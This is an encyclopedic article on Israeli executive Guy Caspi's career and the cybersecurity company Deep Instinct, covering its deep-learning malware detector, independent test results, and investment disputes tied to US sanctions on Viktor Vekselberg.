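# Guy Caspi: from Israeli military technology service to Deep Instinct

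## What did Guy Caspi do before Deep Instinct?

Guy Caspi is an Israeli technology executive and one of the three founders of Deep Instinct, a cybersecurity company from Tel Aviv. He was its chief executive from 2015 until September 2022, when he moved to another post in the company, according to the Israeli business daily Calcalist. Lane Bess succeeded him as chief executive.

Deep Instinct sells protection against malware, which is software written to damage, spy on or take control of a computer. Its products use deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks to find patterns in data without hand-written rules. The network is trained on harmful and harmless files, then classifies each new file before it runs. In CIO Influence's 2022 *ITechnology Interview with Guy Caspi, Co-Founder and CEO at Deep Instinct*, Caspi said the software classifies a file in under 20 milliseconds and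 wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files. Those are the company's own figures. The main selling point is defence against "zero-day" threats. The company's marketing uses the term for any attack that defenders have not seen before, though strictly a zero-day exploits a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

Caspi was well into a career before Deep Instinct. Most published information about it comes from short company biographies and interviews, which do not always agree. The Israeli business press is more precise about the years after 2010, mainly because Caspi's previous company, Fifth Dimension, hired a famous general.

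### Military service

Many founders of Israeli cybersecurity companies served in technical units of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), and Caspi says he did too. In an interview on the security trade site IFSEC Insider, he spoke of applying mathematics and machine learning in "a technology elite unit" of the IDF. By 2022 he was calling it a "cyber elite team" with a critical role in national security. The 2016 Tom's Hardware article *Deep Instinct* introduced Caspi and his co-founder Eli David as IDF cybersecurity veterans.

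None of these accounts gives Caspi's unit, rank or dates of service. They therefore don't establish whether he served in Unit 8200, the IDF signals intelligence unit that many Israeli technology founders come from. Deep Instinct's *Leadership Team* page mentions Unit 8200, but in the biography of a colleague, Shimon Oren, who spent 14 years there as an officer before joining the company in 2016.

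The length of his service is nearly as uncertain. An August 2016 headline on Infodifesa, an Italian defence news site, put it at ten years in an elite army unit. The biography on the World Economic Forum's *Guy Caspi* page gives a total of 15 years for work in the IDF, financial institutions and intelligence organisations around the world. The two figures are compatible, since ten years in the army would leave five for the other work. It is unclear from the biography whether the financial institutions and intelligence organisations were Caspi's employers or his customers.

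### Degrees, patents and the "leading mathematician"

The same World Economic Forum biography calls Caspi "a leading mathematician and a data scientist global expert". It lists a B.Sc., an M.Sc. and an MBA from unnamed Israeli and American universities, and gives the subjects as mathematics, machine learning and business. The text dates back to at least April 2016, when it appeared below an article that Caspi (2016) wrote for the magazine Cyber Warnings. Leaders, an American business magazine, printed most of it in 2017.

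Later biographies describe his education differently. The one beneath the 2022 interview lists a master's degree from the Hebrew University in Jerusalem and a Global Executive Program run jointly by the MIT Sloan business school and the Technion, Israel's institute of technology. The Org's *Guy Caspi*, a profile on a site that publishes company organisation charts, adds that the programme lasted a year and gives his background as computer science and finance. Neither biography calls him a mathematician or mentions the bachelor's degree or the MBA.

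The two sets of degrees do not strictly contradict each other, since a short biography can leave things out. The Hebrew University master's may well be the M.Sc. in the earlier version. The MBA is harder to match. The MIT Sloan programme could be the American part of the earlier version, but executive programmes commonly end in a certificate, and neither version states who awarded an MBA or when. The later version is safer to repeat because it names institutions that someone could check with.

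The biographies that call Caspi a "leading mathematician" mention no theorem, publication or academic post to support the description. Justia's *Patents by Inventor Guy CASPI* lists five granted US patents, dated from January 2019 to April 2021, all assigned to Deep Instinct. The other two founders, Eli David and Nadav Maman, are co-inventors on every one.

The earliest of the five, filed in November 2015, covers training a malware detector. Each file is turned into a vector (a list of numbers), either by checking it against a dictionary of features or by converting it into an image, and a deep learning algorithm then estimates whether the file is malware. A patent granted in March 2020 has an identical abstract. Another, filed in December 2015, covers data that devices exchange. A neural network receives current data and a fraction of the past data and reconstructs this input, and the system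 can report an anomaly where the reconstruction differs from the real data. Of the remaining two patents, one concerns malicious web pages and uses separate neural networks for text and other content, and the other concerns sorting known malware into categories.

All this work is applied machine learning. It reasonably supports the description "data scientist", although a list of inventors does not show who contributed what. It has little bearing on his standing in mathematics.

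The five grants are also easy to confuse with the five patent applications that Deep Instinct (2016) announced in a press release of 1 March 2016. According to the release, the applications had more than 150 independent claims between them, and Caspi said that to his knowledge no other company had filed so broad a range of such patents. Only two of the grants on Justia's list have filing dates before that announcement. The other announced applications may name different inventors, or may never have been published in the United States.

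### Comverse, Tamares Telecom and BunkerSec

Caspi said in the 2022 interview that he moved from the army to the private sector and joined Comverse, a telecommunications software group, where he spent a decade in senior executive positions covering product development and sales. The Israeli business daily Globes also reported in September 2015 that he had spent ten years in senior roles at Comverse. His World Economic Forum biography describes him as "president and general manager of a leading division at Comverse/Verint Group" but does not identify the division.

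Biographies of Caspi may name Comverse, Verint and Mavenir for this period, but all three refer to the same job, since Caspi said in the interview that Comverse "later became" Verint and Mavenir. The Org's profile is harder to explain. It gives him 25 years in Nasdaq technology corporations, 17 of them in product, operations and general management posts. Comverse accounts for only ten of the 25 years, and both his next employer and Deep Instinct were privately held. Either the total includes companies the profile doesn't name, or it counts his whole career as time in publicly traded companies.

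That next employer was Tamares Telecom, which Caspi co-founded and then led as chief executive. It belonged to Tamares, the private investment group of the businessman Poju Zabludowicz, and its business was an undersea cable. The Jewish Chronicle's *Zabludowicz's boost to Israeli cyber surfers* (2011) reported that the government had chosen Tamares to build a second Mediterranean link after Israel had depended on a single supplier for 15 years. The newspaper put the investment at hundreds of millions of shekels and expected service to begin within about a year. By August 2012, Fiber Optics Online (2012) was describing Tamares Telecom as the operator of a new fibre-optic network from Israel to communications hubs abroad. Globes later named the mobile operator Golan Telecom and the Palestinian Telecommunication Group as reported customers.

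Caspi may already have left by the time of that description. Globes dated his departure to June 2012, while another published account has him as chief executive until 2013. The Globes version deserves more weight because it gives a month and names the company he went to, BunkerSec, which he joined alongside Gonen Vardi, a reserve lieutenant colonel. Meir Dagan, a former head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, sat on BunkerSec's board. Globes did not report what BunkerSec sold, what title Caspi held or how long he stayed, so the two years before Fifth Dimension remain the least documented part of his business career.

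### Fifth Dimension

Caspi and Doron Cohen founded Fifth Dimension in 2014, with Caspi as chief executive and Cohen as deputy chairman. The company built data-analysis software for police forces, security agencies and financial institutions. Calcalist's *Predictive Analytics Company Fifth Dimension Shuts Down* (2018) described the company's field as predictive policing and threat assessment, and said its system recognised unusual behaviour and picked out possible criminal or terrorist activity. In marketing quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the company called the software an investigation platform that would help police analysts solve more cases faster.

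A patent application, *Methods Of Storing And Querying Data, And Systems Thereof* (Caspi, Cohen and colleagues, 2017), gives some idea of the engineering. It describes a way to search several databases with different structures. The system breaks a query into sub-queries, uses a routing table to send them to the right databases, and updates the table when somebody inserts new data. An investigator could use this to search records held in several incompatible systems.

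In September 2015 Fifth Dimension appointed Benny Gantz as chairman. Gantz had retired that year from the military's highest post, chief of staff, and his appointment drew press coverage to the secretive start-up. The Times of Israel's *Former IDF chief of staff goes high tech* identified Caspi as the company's head and reported that it had dozens of workers, most of them mathematicians. Gantz told the press that intelligence work had shifted from collecting information to fusing and processing it. According to Globes, the company had by then raised tens of millions of dollars in three rounds, most recently from Columbus Nova, an American investment firm with ties to the Russian businessman Viktor Vekselberg.

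While reporting the appointment, Globes also searched business databases for the people involved and found Caspi listed as a founding partner of a second new company, Deep Instinct. Cohen and Yoel Neeman, an attorney at the law firm Tadmor & Co., were directors of both companies. Globes thought the database's description of Deep Instinct sounded much like Fifth Dimension's. Fifth Dimension replied that they were not the same company.

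The reply is consistent with the patents and the products. Fifth Dimension Holdings applied for the database patent in its own name, and the malware patents belong to Deep Instinct. Deep Instinct's product examined files for malicious code, while Fifth Dimension's searched an agency's data for suspicious people and events. But the overlap in personnel went beyond the two boards. Three of the five Deep Instinct patents name Cohen and Neeman as inventors alongside Caspi, and the Fifth Dimension application, filed in May 2016, names Eli David, whose research was central to Deep Instinct. For at least part of 2015 and 2016, then, a small group of people was developing technology for both companies. The lists of directors and inventors don't show how they divided their time or whether the companies shared any code.

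It is also unclear when Caspi left Fifth Dimension. Globes' *US gov't torpedoed Fifth Dimension sale to NSO*, from December 2018, reports that he left the company's management and then founded Deep Instinct. That order cannot be right, because a September 2015 Globes article had Caspi running Fifth Dimension when Deep Instinct already existed. Another account dates his departure to 2016, but the magazine Leaders introduced him in a 2017 interview as chief executive of both companies. Leaders may have used an old title, or Caspi may have kept the post after 2016. He had certainly left by December 2018, when Cohen was chief executive and answering questions about the company's collapse.

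In July, Orbach (2018) reported in *Predictive Analytics Company Fifth Dimension Lays Off Dozens of Employees* that Fifth Dimension was laying off staff, after employing more than 100 people at its peak. In the autumn it held talks about a sale to NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus phone spyware. The talks failed, and in December the company announced that it was closing and laid off its last 32 employees. Sources told Globes that the cause was American sanctions on Vekselberg, which cut off money the company was counting on and scared away both NSO's owners and American police customers. The company cited only investment difficulties beyond its control. Ram Ben-Barak, a former deputy head of the Mossad who had advised the company, told The Jerusalem Post that the break-up had nothing to do with management.

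Estimates of the money that went into Fifth Dimension vary. Orbach reported $50 million raised by July 2018, Globes reported $40 million invested by December, and The Jerusalem Post reported about 250 million shekels spent over four years, then worth more than $60 million. Accounts of what became of the technology also differ. Ben-Barak told Calcalist that the company had already sold its products, whereas Globes reported that it was still negotiating with an Israeli government agency and a private technology company, and that the price would probably not cover the investment. Calcalist's *Fifth Dimension* page lists an April 2019 story about the appointment of a receiver, an outside official who takes control of a failed company's assets.

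## How was Deep Instinct founded, and how does its technology work?

Caspi told IFSEC Insider in about 2016 that Deep Instinct dated from 2014, but in 2022 he told CIO Influence that it dated from 2015. *Preemptive Data Security, Powered by Deep Learning*, on the company's website, also gives 2015. Caspi didn't explain the difference in either interview. The founders may have started work in 2014 and formally set up the company a year later.

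The secret phase ended on 3 November 2015, when Deep Instinct (2015) announced what it called the first commercially available security product based on deep learning. The announcement introduced Caspi as chief executive and David as head of the research group. Caspi had still been running Fifth Dimension that September. By the time of the IFSEC interview, the company had 65 employees.

### What each founder brought

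Caspi's contribution was mainly managerial. His World Economic Forum biography credits him with taking new technology from research to sale, and with leading some of the largest government cyber and data projects in Israel and other countries. He told IFSEC Insider the same about the government projects but did not name any.

The neural-network research came from David, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University. *Deep neural networks will be in the 21st century what electricity was*, an interview on the Israeli science news site Hayadan, credits him with more than 40 publications, mostly on deep learning and genetic algorithms. Genetic algorithms improve a set of candidate solutions by repeatedly varying them and selecting among them. David used both deep learning and genetic algorithms in Falcon, a chess program that came second in a world speed chess championship.

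Maman's role is less clear. The launch announcement does not mention him, and the company's website lists him as a founder without describing his background. He is named on the company's patents, which suggests that he did engineering work on the product but does not show what kind.

Caspi said he started the company because he was dissatisfied with the security products then on sale. Most of them, he said, looked for signs of an attack only after a malicious file had run, when detection was often "too little too late". He compared them to a doctor who can act only after the patient has touched the poison, and Deep Instinct to one who tells the patient not to touch it.

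### How the product judges a file

The oldest way to recognise malware is by signature. Analysts obtain a malicious program, study it and write a pattern that identifies it, which customers receive in an update. In the conference paper *DeepSign*, David and his Bar-Ilan colleague Netanyahu (2015) described two weaknesses of this method. The malware keeps infecting computers while the analysts work, and its author can usually evade the signature by changing a small part of the code.

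Conventional machine learning handles such changes better because it uses many characteristics of a file at once, but a human expert first has to choose those characteristics, known as features. David explained the problem to Hayadan using face recognition. An expert might reduce a photograph of millions of pixels to a few dozen measurements, such as the distance between the pupils, and the software learns only from those measurements. A deep network can learn which patterns matter directly from the pixels.

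Deep Instinct applied this idea to files. It began by collecting files already labelled malicious or harmless, tens of millions of them by 2016 according to Tom's Hardware. In a blog post about a later product test, Deep Instinct (2021) put the number at hundreds of millions. The company breaks each file into small pieces and feeds them to the network as strings of bits. The network predicts whether the file is malicious, and the training software adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce its errors. Training takes hours or days on a cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Caspi told IFSEC Insider that the company had written its own deep learning library instead of using an open-source one.

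The company then sends the finished network to customers' computers and phones inside a small program. The network doesn't change as it scans files on the device, so it needs little computing power and no internet connection. When a new file arrives, the network scores it, and the program blocks it if the score is above a cut-off. With any classifier of this kind, a stricter cut-off catches more malware but also blocks more harmless files.

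A fixed network also becomes outdated, and Devoteam's *What is Deep Instinct?*, an article by a technology consultancy, says the company issues a new version two or three times a year. The company presents this as a strength, since customers of signature-based products need constant updates. Its best example is in Deep Instinct's *Always Thinking Always Protecting*, a slide presentation from about 2017, which reports that a ten-month-old version blocked the Spora ransomware on a customer's machine at least 45 days before Spora became publicly known. One success can't show how often an old version fails, but it illustrates what the company means by predicting a threat.

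In the same slides, the company said that its network used 100% of a file's raw data, compared with 2.5% to 5% for ordinary machine learning. These percentages measure how much of the data is used as input, not how much of it is useful. The method also does not have to start from raw data, since the company's earliest patent includes a feature dictionary, although software can compile such a dictionary without an expert.

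The product has also changed from its original design. The slides list behavioural analysis, which means watching what a program does while it runs, among the things Deep Instinct did not use. In 2022 Caspi told CIO Influence that the version for computers added "dynamic and behavioral analysis" to stop attacks that inject code directly into memory. The product still relied mainly on judging files before they ran.

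### The DeepSign experiment

David presented *DeepSign* at a neural-network conference in Killarney, Ireland, in July 2015, four months before the company's launch. *DeepSign* is the main published research behind the founders' claim to expertise, but it tested a different task from the one the product performs.

David and Netanyahu took 1,800 malicious programs, 300 from each of six families, including the banking trojan Zeus and the spying tool DarkComet. They ran each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that logs the files a program creates, the websites it contacts and the system functions it calls. They treated each log as plain text, discarded the terms that appeared in every log, and kept the 20,000 most common of the rest. They then represented each program as a string of 20,000 ones and zeros showing which of those terms its log contained.

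An eight-layer network compressed each string in stages, from 20,000 values to 5,000 and eventually to 30, which served as the program's signature. The researchers trained it one layer at a time as a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct an original input from a slightly corrupted version. The small changes that malware authors keep making should therefore have little effect on the signature. Training took less than two days on a single graphics card.

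The network had so far been trained without family names. To test the signatures, the researchers used 1,200 programs for training and held back 600 for testing. Assigning each test program the family of its nearest neighbour was correct 95.3% of the time, and a support vector machine, a standard classifier, reached 96.4%. The best result, 98.6%, came from adding an output layer to the network and training it further with the family names. That is about eight mistakes in 600, compared with about 500 for random guessing.

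The result is strong, but the data contained no harmless programs, so the experiment measured how well the network could tell one kind of malware from another and could not produce a false-positive rate. The researchers also split the programs at random, so the test variants were not necessarily newer than the training ones. The method requires a program to run before it can be classified, whereas Deep Instinct's selling point is a verdict before the program runs. The paper supports the general idea that deep networks can find stable patterns in malware, but its 98.6% result is not evidence about Deep Instinct's product.

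### Performance claims and independent tests

In the 2022 interview, Caspi also said that the product had "proven to be immune" to adversarial attacks, in which somebody designs a file to fool the network. The company still advertises the 20-millisecond and 0.1% figures, along with a detection rate above 99% for unknown threats. In the slides from about 2017, it claimed a false positive rate below 0.013%, nearly eight times lower than the current 0.1%.

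Tom's Hardware reported that in an early test at the University of Göttingen and Siemens, Deep Instinct recognised 98.86% of 16,000 malware samples, while established antivirus products averaged 61%. Deep Instinct had trained its network on about 8,000 of those samples, but even if every miss fell among the other 8,000, it would still have recognised about 97.7% of the unfamiliar samples. The article gave no false-positive rate for the test.

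The British company SE Labs has since tested the product several times. In its *Deep Instinct Threat Prevention Evaluation* (2019), which Deep Instinct commissioned, SE Labs launched 60 attacks from ten known campaigns and 30 that it had built itself using known techniques. The product stopped all 90 using a six-month-old neural network, and flagged none of many thousands of legitimate files. The 30 new attacks are the better evidence, because some of the known malware was up to three years old and could have been in the training data. The product's one weakness was that it left eight of ten malicious scripts on the disk after blocking them.

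SE Labs also runs quarterly comparisons in which every product faces the same threats under the same conditions, according to its *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026). The results for Deep Instinct come from the company's 2021 blog post and two SE Labs summary sheets, *Enterprise Endpoint Security Test* (2022) and *Security Evaluation Factsheet Deep Instinct D-Client* (2026).

| Round | Protection rating | Targeted attacks | Legitimate accuracy | False positives | Source |
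|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2021 | 100% | 25 of 25 stopped | 100% | None | Deep Instinct |
| January–March 2022 | 90% | 76% | 91% | 3% | SE Labs |
| January–March 2026 | 92% | 21 stopped | 92% | 1% | SE Labs |

Under the protection rating rules in SE Labs' *Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2022), a product earns two points for blocking a threat and one for detecting it, and loses five if the threat takes over the computer. The rating can therefore differ from the share of attacks stopped, which is how Deep Instinct could have an overall score of 95% against attacks in 2026 and a protection rating of only 92%.

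Deep Instinct handled common malware well in both of the later rounds. It scored 100% against general attacks in 2022 and stopped 74 in 2026. Most of its failures were in targeted attacks, where testers imitate an intruder pursuing a particular group of victims. These attacks are similar to the unfamiliar threats that the company says it handles best. Competitors did better in 2026, according to an undated SE Labs release. The release appears to describe the same round, since its products match the vendors in *SE Labs Q1 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), a listing by the industry standards body AMTSO. Half of the enterprise products stopped every targeted attack. Deep Instinct received an AA award, while the eight other products named in the release earned either the higher AAA or a perfect accuracy rating.

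The false-positive figures in the table are well above 0.1%, but they do not refute Caspi's claim, because the rate depends heavily on which harmless files a tester chooses. SE Labs also gives popular software more weight in its accuracy rating. A tester would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen harmless files without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. The 2019 evaluation used enough files, but many came from Microsoft and would be easy for any product to recognise.

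The company's preferred evidence is a 2022 assessment by the American security firm Unit 221B. TechSpective's *Proof Is In The Pudding For Deep Instinct* (2022) reported that Deep Instinct had invited the firm to test its claims. According to a Deep Instinct press release (2022), the product stopped every "unknown" attack and 96.4% of "custom" ones, for a combined accuracy of 99.78%. Nobody had publicly disclosed the unknown attacks before the tested version came out, and Unit 221B made the custom ones itself. If the combined figure simply pools the two groups, custom attacks made up only about 6% of the total, so the figure mostly reflects the easier test. Devoteam adds that Unit 221B found no false positives. In Deep Instinct's *Q&A with Unit 221B CEO Lance James* (2022), James did not list speed among the claims tested.

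Unit 221B's work is also relevant to the claim of immunity, because its staff designed the custom attacks to evade Deep Instinct's engine. By the company's own figures, 3.6% succeeded. Researchers have repeatedly found that attackers can fool learned malware detectors. Caspi responded that Deep Instinct had built its networks specifically for security, but elsewhere in the same interview he said that the extra behavioural layers helped the product "better protect" against evasion, which is a more modest and more believable claim than immunity. James, who praised the product warmly, said that no vendor stops all threats.

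### What a 0.1% false-positive rate means in practice

A small error rate can still produce many false alarms, because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a large organisation checks one million harmless files and 100 malicious ones. With a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the product would catch 99 of the malicious files but also flag 1,000 harmless ones, so only 9% of the 1,099 alarms would be real.

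Better detection would barely help, because catching the last malicious file would add only one true alarm to the existing 99. Lowering the false-positive rate would help far more. Deep Instinct once advertised a rate of 0.013%, at which the same million files would produce 130 false alarms and 43% of all alarms would be real. Actual numbers depend on how many of an organisation's files are new or unusual, and on whether administrators have approved trusted software in advance.

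The Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives runs separate tests for false alarms. Its *Details of False Alarms* (2026) states that no product is immune from them. Its *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) warns that a single false positive reported by a customer can cause a lot of engineering and support work, and sometimes means lost data or an unavailable system. False alarms matter especially for a product that blocks files before they run, because a mistake can stop a legitimate program from starting.

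## Who invested in Deep Instinct in 2017, and what was Nvidia's part?

Deep Instinct announced in July 2017 that it had raised $32 million. The investors included Nvidia, the American maker of GPUs, and the investment firm Coatue Management, but the announcement did not include the amount either one invested. The only published amount for a single investor is $13 million, from a fund that invested Viktor Vekselberg's money. Vekselberg is a Russian businessman who had also backed Fifth Dimension. Two years after the announcement, when the United States had already sanctioned Vekselberg, Deep Instinct rewrote it.

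### The Nvidia award and the need for GPUs

Deep Instinct depended on Nvidia's chips before Nvidia invested in it. Its engineers spent more than a year writing software to run on them. Eli David called this the smartest decision the company had made, speaking on 10 May 2017 at the first Inception Awards, Nvidia's contest for AI start-ups. More than 600 companies had entered, according to VentureBeat's *6 AI startups win $1.5 million in prizes at Nvidia Inception event* (2017), and 14 had pitched to a panel that included Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Deep Instinct won the title "Most Disruptive Startup" and $375,000. Its category had more than 250 entrants, according to VentureBeat's *Nvidia selects 5 most disruptive AI startups*, published that April.

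In the press release about the award, Deep Instinct (2017) quoted David as saying that training the network took "a little over a single day" on Nvidia's GPUs and would have taken more than three months on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Three months is about 90 days, so the GPUs were very roughly 75 to 90 times faster. David did not state how many chips of each kind he was comparing.

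GPUs help because a neural network mostly does multiplications and additions that do not depend on one another. A CPU has a few powerful cores and does relatively few of these calculations at once, while a GPU spreads them over thousands of simple cores. Training needs an enormous number of calculations because the software works out a correction to the weights for every file in the collection, usually several times, and by May 2017 the collection held hundreds of millions of files.

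On a customer's device, the finished network only has to score one file at a time. Deep Instinct later gave a figure of 20 milliseconds per file, a delay that a user would not notice when opening a download. At that speed, a single pass through 200 million files would take 46 days, not counting the time needed to adjust the weights.

VentureBeat reported that the company also shrank the finished network by pruning 95% of "unnecessary processing threads", which probably refers to connections between the network's artificial neurons. If so, the device does only about a twentieth of the original arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Invests In Deep Instinct, A Deep Learning-Based Cybersecurity Startup* stated that the product could run on any type of device, but also that it needed "a powerful enough GPU". The GPU requirement is hard to believe, because the company sold the software for phones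 and ordinary office computers. It may apply to training the network rather than running it.

### The Technology Pioneer award

Deep Instinct received a second award on 14 June 2017, when the World Economic Forum named it one of the year's Technology Pioneers. The Forum's *Power-Generating Windows, An Artificial Brain to Beat Hackers* (2017) describes the 30 winners as start-ups and growing companies, and Deep Instinct was one of two from Israel. A committee of more than 60 academics, entrepreneurs, investors and executives chose the winners from hundreds of candidates, according to Deep Instinct's *World Economic Forum Awards Technology Pioneer* (2017). The committee's criteria included innovation, potential impact and leadership.

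The award therefore belongs to the company, and biographies that call Caspi himself a Technology Pioneer are mistaken. The mistake is easy to make, since Caspi accepted the award on the company's behalf and the Forum also hosts a page about him.

### Two versions of the July announcement

The $32 million was a Series B, usually a start-up's second large round of investment. Caspi said the money would speed up sales in the United States and elsewhere. Deep Instinct hoped to supplement some customers' existing security software and replace that of others.

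On 12 July 2017, Globes' *Cybersecurity co Deep Instinct raises $32m* and FinSMEs (2017) reported that CNTP had led Deep Instinct's $32m funding round. Nvidia and Coatue had taken part as "strategic investors", meaning investors with a business interest in a company beyond the financial return. Mohsen Moazami, the founding managing director of CNTP and a former Cisco executive, was joining the board. PYMNTS's *Deep Instinct Raises $32M In Venture Funding* attributed the statement about CNTP to the company's own press release.

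In the version of the release now on its website, Deep Instinct (2017) states that "a number of strategic investors", including Nvidia and Coatue, led the round. This version omits CNTP and the new director, but the quotations from Caspi, Nvidia's Jeff Herbst and Lane Bess, then Deep Instinct's chairman, are the same. It also changes Nvidia's role from participant to joint leader, which the coverage at the time does not support.

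Deep Instinct had probably received some of the $32 million before July. In April, VentureBeat reported that the company had already raised $50 million from Blumberg Capital, UST Global, CNTP and Cerracap. Another $32 million would bring the total to $82 million, but the Israeli research firm IVC counted only $64 million over three rounds as late as July 2019. If IVC's total is right, at least $18 million of the April figure must have been part of the round announced in July.

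### What Nvidia put in

Nvidia published its own statement, which AIwire's *NVIDIA Invests in Cyber Security Startup Deep Instinct* (2017) reprinted on 13 July. The statement confirms the investment but does not mention a sum, a percentage or a board seat. Nvidia presented the deal as one of a series, having added eight companies in four countries to its portfolio over the previous year. One of them, the data-mining start-up Datalogue, had also been a finalist in the Inception contest.

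If all $13 million from Vekselberg's fund went into the Series B, then Nvidia, Coatue and the existing investors put in $19 million between them. Nvidia's share could have been any amount below that.

Nvidia's support is weaker evidence for the product than it may appear. The July release cited the Inception award alongside the investment, but both came from Nvidia, and Thomas Laffont of Coatue had been one of the contest's judges. This was not improper, but it means the award and the investments were not independent judgements. Nvidia's statement also repeated Deep Instinct's claim to detect 99% of attacks, against about 80% for conventional products. Tom's Hardware noted that established antivirus programs had recently scored between 92% and 100% in AV-Comparatives' tests, but cautioned that automated tests might miss the most advanced attacks.

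Herbst was Nvidia's vice president of business development, and his job included its investments in start-ups. He later sat on Deep Instinct's board. Deep Instinct's undated *Board of directors* page lists him while he still worked for Nvidia, and his biography there, evidently written for Nvidia, refers to "our worldwide business development efforts". The page doesn't give the date or reason he joined. It also lists Deborah Hopkins, who joined after the board departures of May 2018, so it doesn't show that Herbst became a director in 2017. Nvidia's investment is the most likely reason for his seat, but he may have joined the board some time after it. NoCamels (2020) reported that Nvidia invested again in 2020.

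### Vekselberg's investment and the sanctions

The company changed the release in July 2019, when Calcalist was asking about its Russian investor. The resulting article, *Following U.S. Sanctions, Israeli Cybersecurity Company Renounces Once-Boasted Ties to Russian Oligarch* (Ganon, Ravet and colleagues, 2019), reported that Vekselberg had invested $13 million in Deep Instinct through a fund called Israeli VC Partners (IVCP). The fund held 13.9% of the company, a stake worth around $28.5 million at a valuation of $203 million in March 2019. IVCP had invested about $107 million of Vekselberg's money in six Israeli companies, including the online marketplace Fiverr and Fifth Dimension, which had closed in December 2018.

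CNTP stands for Columbus Nova Technology Partners, a management firm run by Andrew Intrater, an American cousin of Vekselberg. A representative of Intrater told Calcalist that CNTP had managed IVCP's investments but had never owned the fund. In private investment, one party often supplies the money while others decide how to use it. TURBOFAC's *Consolidated Comment on US VC Partners GP LLC et al. v. OFAC*, a legal commentary on the later court case, explains that Americans controlled IVCP and four related funds. IVCP's money came from an offshore company at least half owned by Vekselberg, directly or through his Renova Group.

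The United States imposed sanctions on Vekselberg and Renova in April 2018. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Designates Russian Oligarchs, Officials, and Entities* cites Vekselberg's activity in the Russian energy sector as the legal basis. The sanctions froze his assets under American jurisdiction and generally barred Americans from dealing with him. Foreigners who knowingly helped him with significant transactions risked sanctions themselves.

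The freeze reached IVCP through the Treasury's "50 percent rule". As Courthouse News explained, the Treasury treats any entity at least half owned by a sanctioned person as sanctioned too. According to TURBOFAC, the Treasury applied the rule to the funds because Vekselberg's companies were entitled to most of their proceeds. Without a licence, nobody could then sell the funds' shares, vote with them or use the attached right to appoint directors. Deep Instinct stayed outside the freeze because the 13.9% stake was far below half.

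A frozen shareholder with a board seat can prevent a company from making decisions that need every director's consent. TURBOFAC describes another company in which a frozen fund kept its seat and blocked all such transactions. Yaron Eitan, the Israeli-American businessman who managed IVCP, had been on Deep Instinct's board since June 2016. He told Calcalist that he had to resign in May 2018 because of the sanctions. Moazami also left.

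Intrater and the funds' American managers sued the Treasury on 1 July 2019, arguing that the freeze was an unconstitutional seizure of their property. None of them was under sanctions, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Relative Of Sanctioned Russian Oligarch Sues Treasury Department*. Their complaint concealed the names of the companies the funds had invested in. Calcalist used Israel's company register to identify "Portfolio Company P" as Deep Instinct, and Eitan confirmed it. The managers alleged that IVCP's representative had been forced off the board so that Company P could make decisions that required unanimous consent. They also alleged that the company was looking for ways to force a sale of IVCP's shares.

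### The company's reply

Deep Instinct rejected most of this. It told Calcalist that the 2017 release had named CNTP by mistake. It said that CNTP "was not at all" involved in the round and had never invested in Deep Instinct, which anyone could check in the company register. It attributed any claim to the contrary to incorrect publications.

Deep Instinct said that IVCP had held only a minor stake of several percent, and that the Swiss company Managa AG had bought the fund more than a year earlier. It said it had not been a party to that sale and did not know what had happened between Vekselberg and his partners.

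It also denied forcing anyone off the board. It said the two directors first suspended themselves under pressure from the American authorities, and the fund then dismissed them. Vekselberg's representatives had officially notified Deep Instinct that Eitan and Moazami were no longer managing partners at IVCP. It said the New York court documents had no connection to Deep Instinct.

CNTP may literally never have invested, since the shareholder was IVCP, but the claim that it had no involvement at all is much harder to accept. Intrater's representative said that CNTP used to manage IVCP's investments, and VentureBeat had listed CNTP among Deep Instinct's investors three months before the supposedly mistaken release. According to Calcalist, the original release also introduced Eitan and Moazami as CNTP's representatives on the board. The phrase "several percent" also seems to understate the 13.9%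 stake.

The claim about Managa is harder to judge. The managers' complaint still listed the 13.9% stake as IVCP's in July 2019, but that would fit the company's account if Managa had bought the fund rather than the fund's shares in Deep Instinct. Eitan had never heard of Managa but conceded that Vekselberg could have sold the investment after IVCP stopped managing it.

The lawsuit concerned the managers' rights against the Treasury, so it did not settle the dispute over the board. A judge dismissed their original claims in September 2020 but let them file an amended complaint, and the case was still going a year later.

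IVCP's investment appeared in the Israeli company register about 14 months before the United States imposed sanctions on Vekselberg, so Deep Instinct did not breach them by taking the money, and Calcalist did not accuse Caspi of breaching them. As an American citizen, Eitan could no longer legally discuss IVCP's investments with the companies it had backed. He said that he and Caspi had not exchanged even a text message since the sanctions began.

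## What did Caspi do as chief executive, and what has followed since 2022?

In May 2019, HP announced that it would put Deep Instinct's software on its new laptops, under the largest known contract from Caspi's time as chief executive. The dispute over Vekselberg's shares became public that July. Investors supplied at least another $143 million over the next two years. Since Caspi handed over to Lane Bess in September 2022, the company has cut its staff several times and remained private.

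### The HP contract

HP branded the software Sure Sense. Caspi told Calcalist that every new HP computer would come with Deep Instinct's technology, just as it came with an Intel processor, as Pick (2019) reported in *HP Installing Malware Protection by Israeli Startup Deep Instinct on all PCs*. BusinessWorld's *Cyber firm Deep Instinct gets deal to secure HP laptops* reported a narrower rollout, on HP's latest EliteBook and ZBook models, which HP sells mainly to businesses. The Times of Israel's *HP to install Israeli cybersecurity software in next-generation computers* reported that Deep Instinct still expected the software to protect tens of millions of machines.

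Neither company disclosed the price. An anonymous source told Pick that the deal was worth $150 million over four years, and an industry source quoted by BusinessWorld put it above $150 million over "a few years". The two sources may be the same person. A four-year, $150 million contract would have averaged $37.5 million a year, a large sum for a company that investors had valued at $203 million that March. Deep Instinct does not publish its revenue, so outsiders can't check how much HP eventually paid.

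HP was also a shareholder by February 2020, when NoCamels listed it and Samsung among the earlier investors. A four-year contract would have expired in 2023, and it is unknown whether HP renewed it.

### The funding rounds of 2020 and 2021

The February 2020 round raised $43 million, according to NoCamels. Millennium New Horizons, an American technology fund, led the round. The other investors included Nvidia, the South Korean group LG and the London investment firm Unbound.

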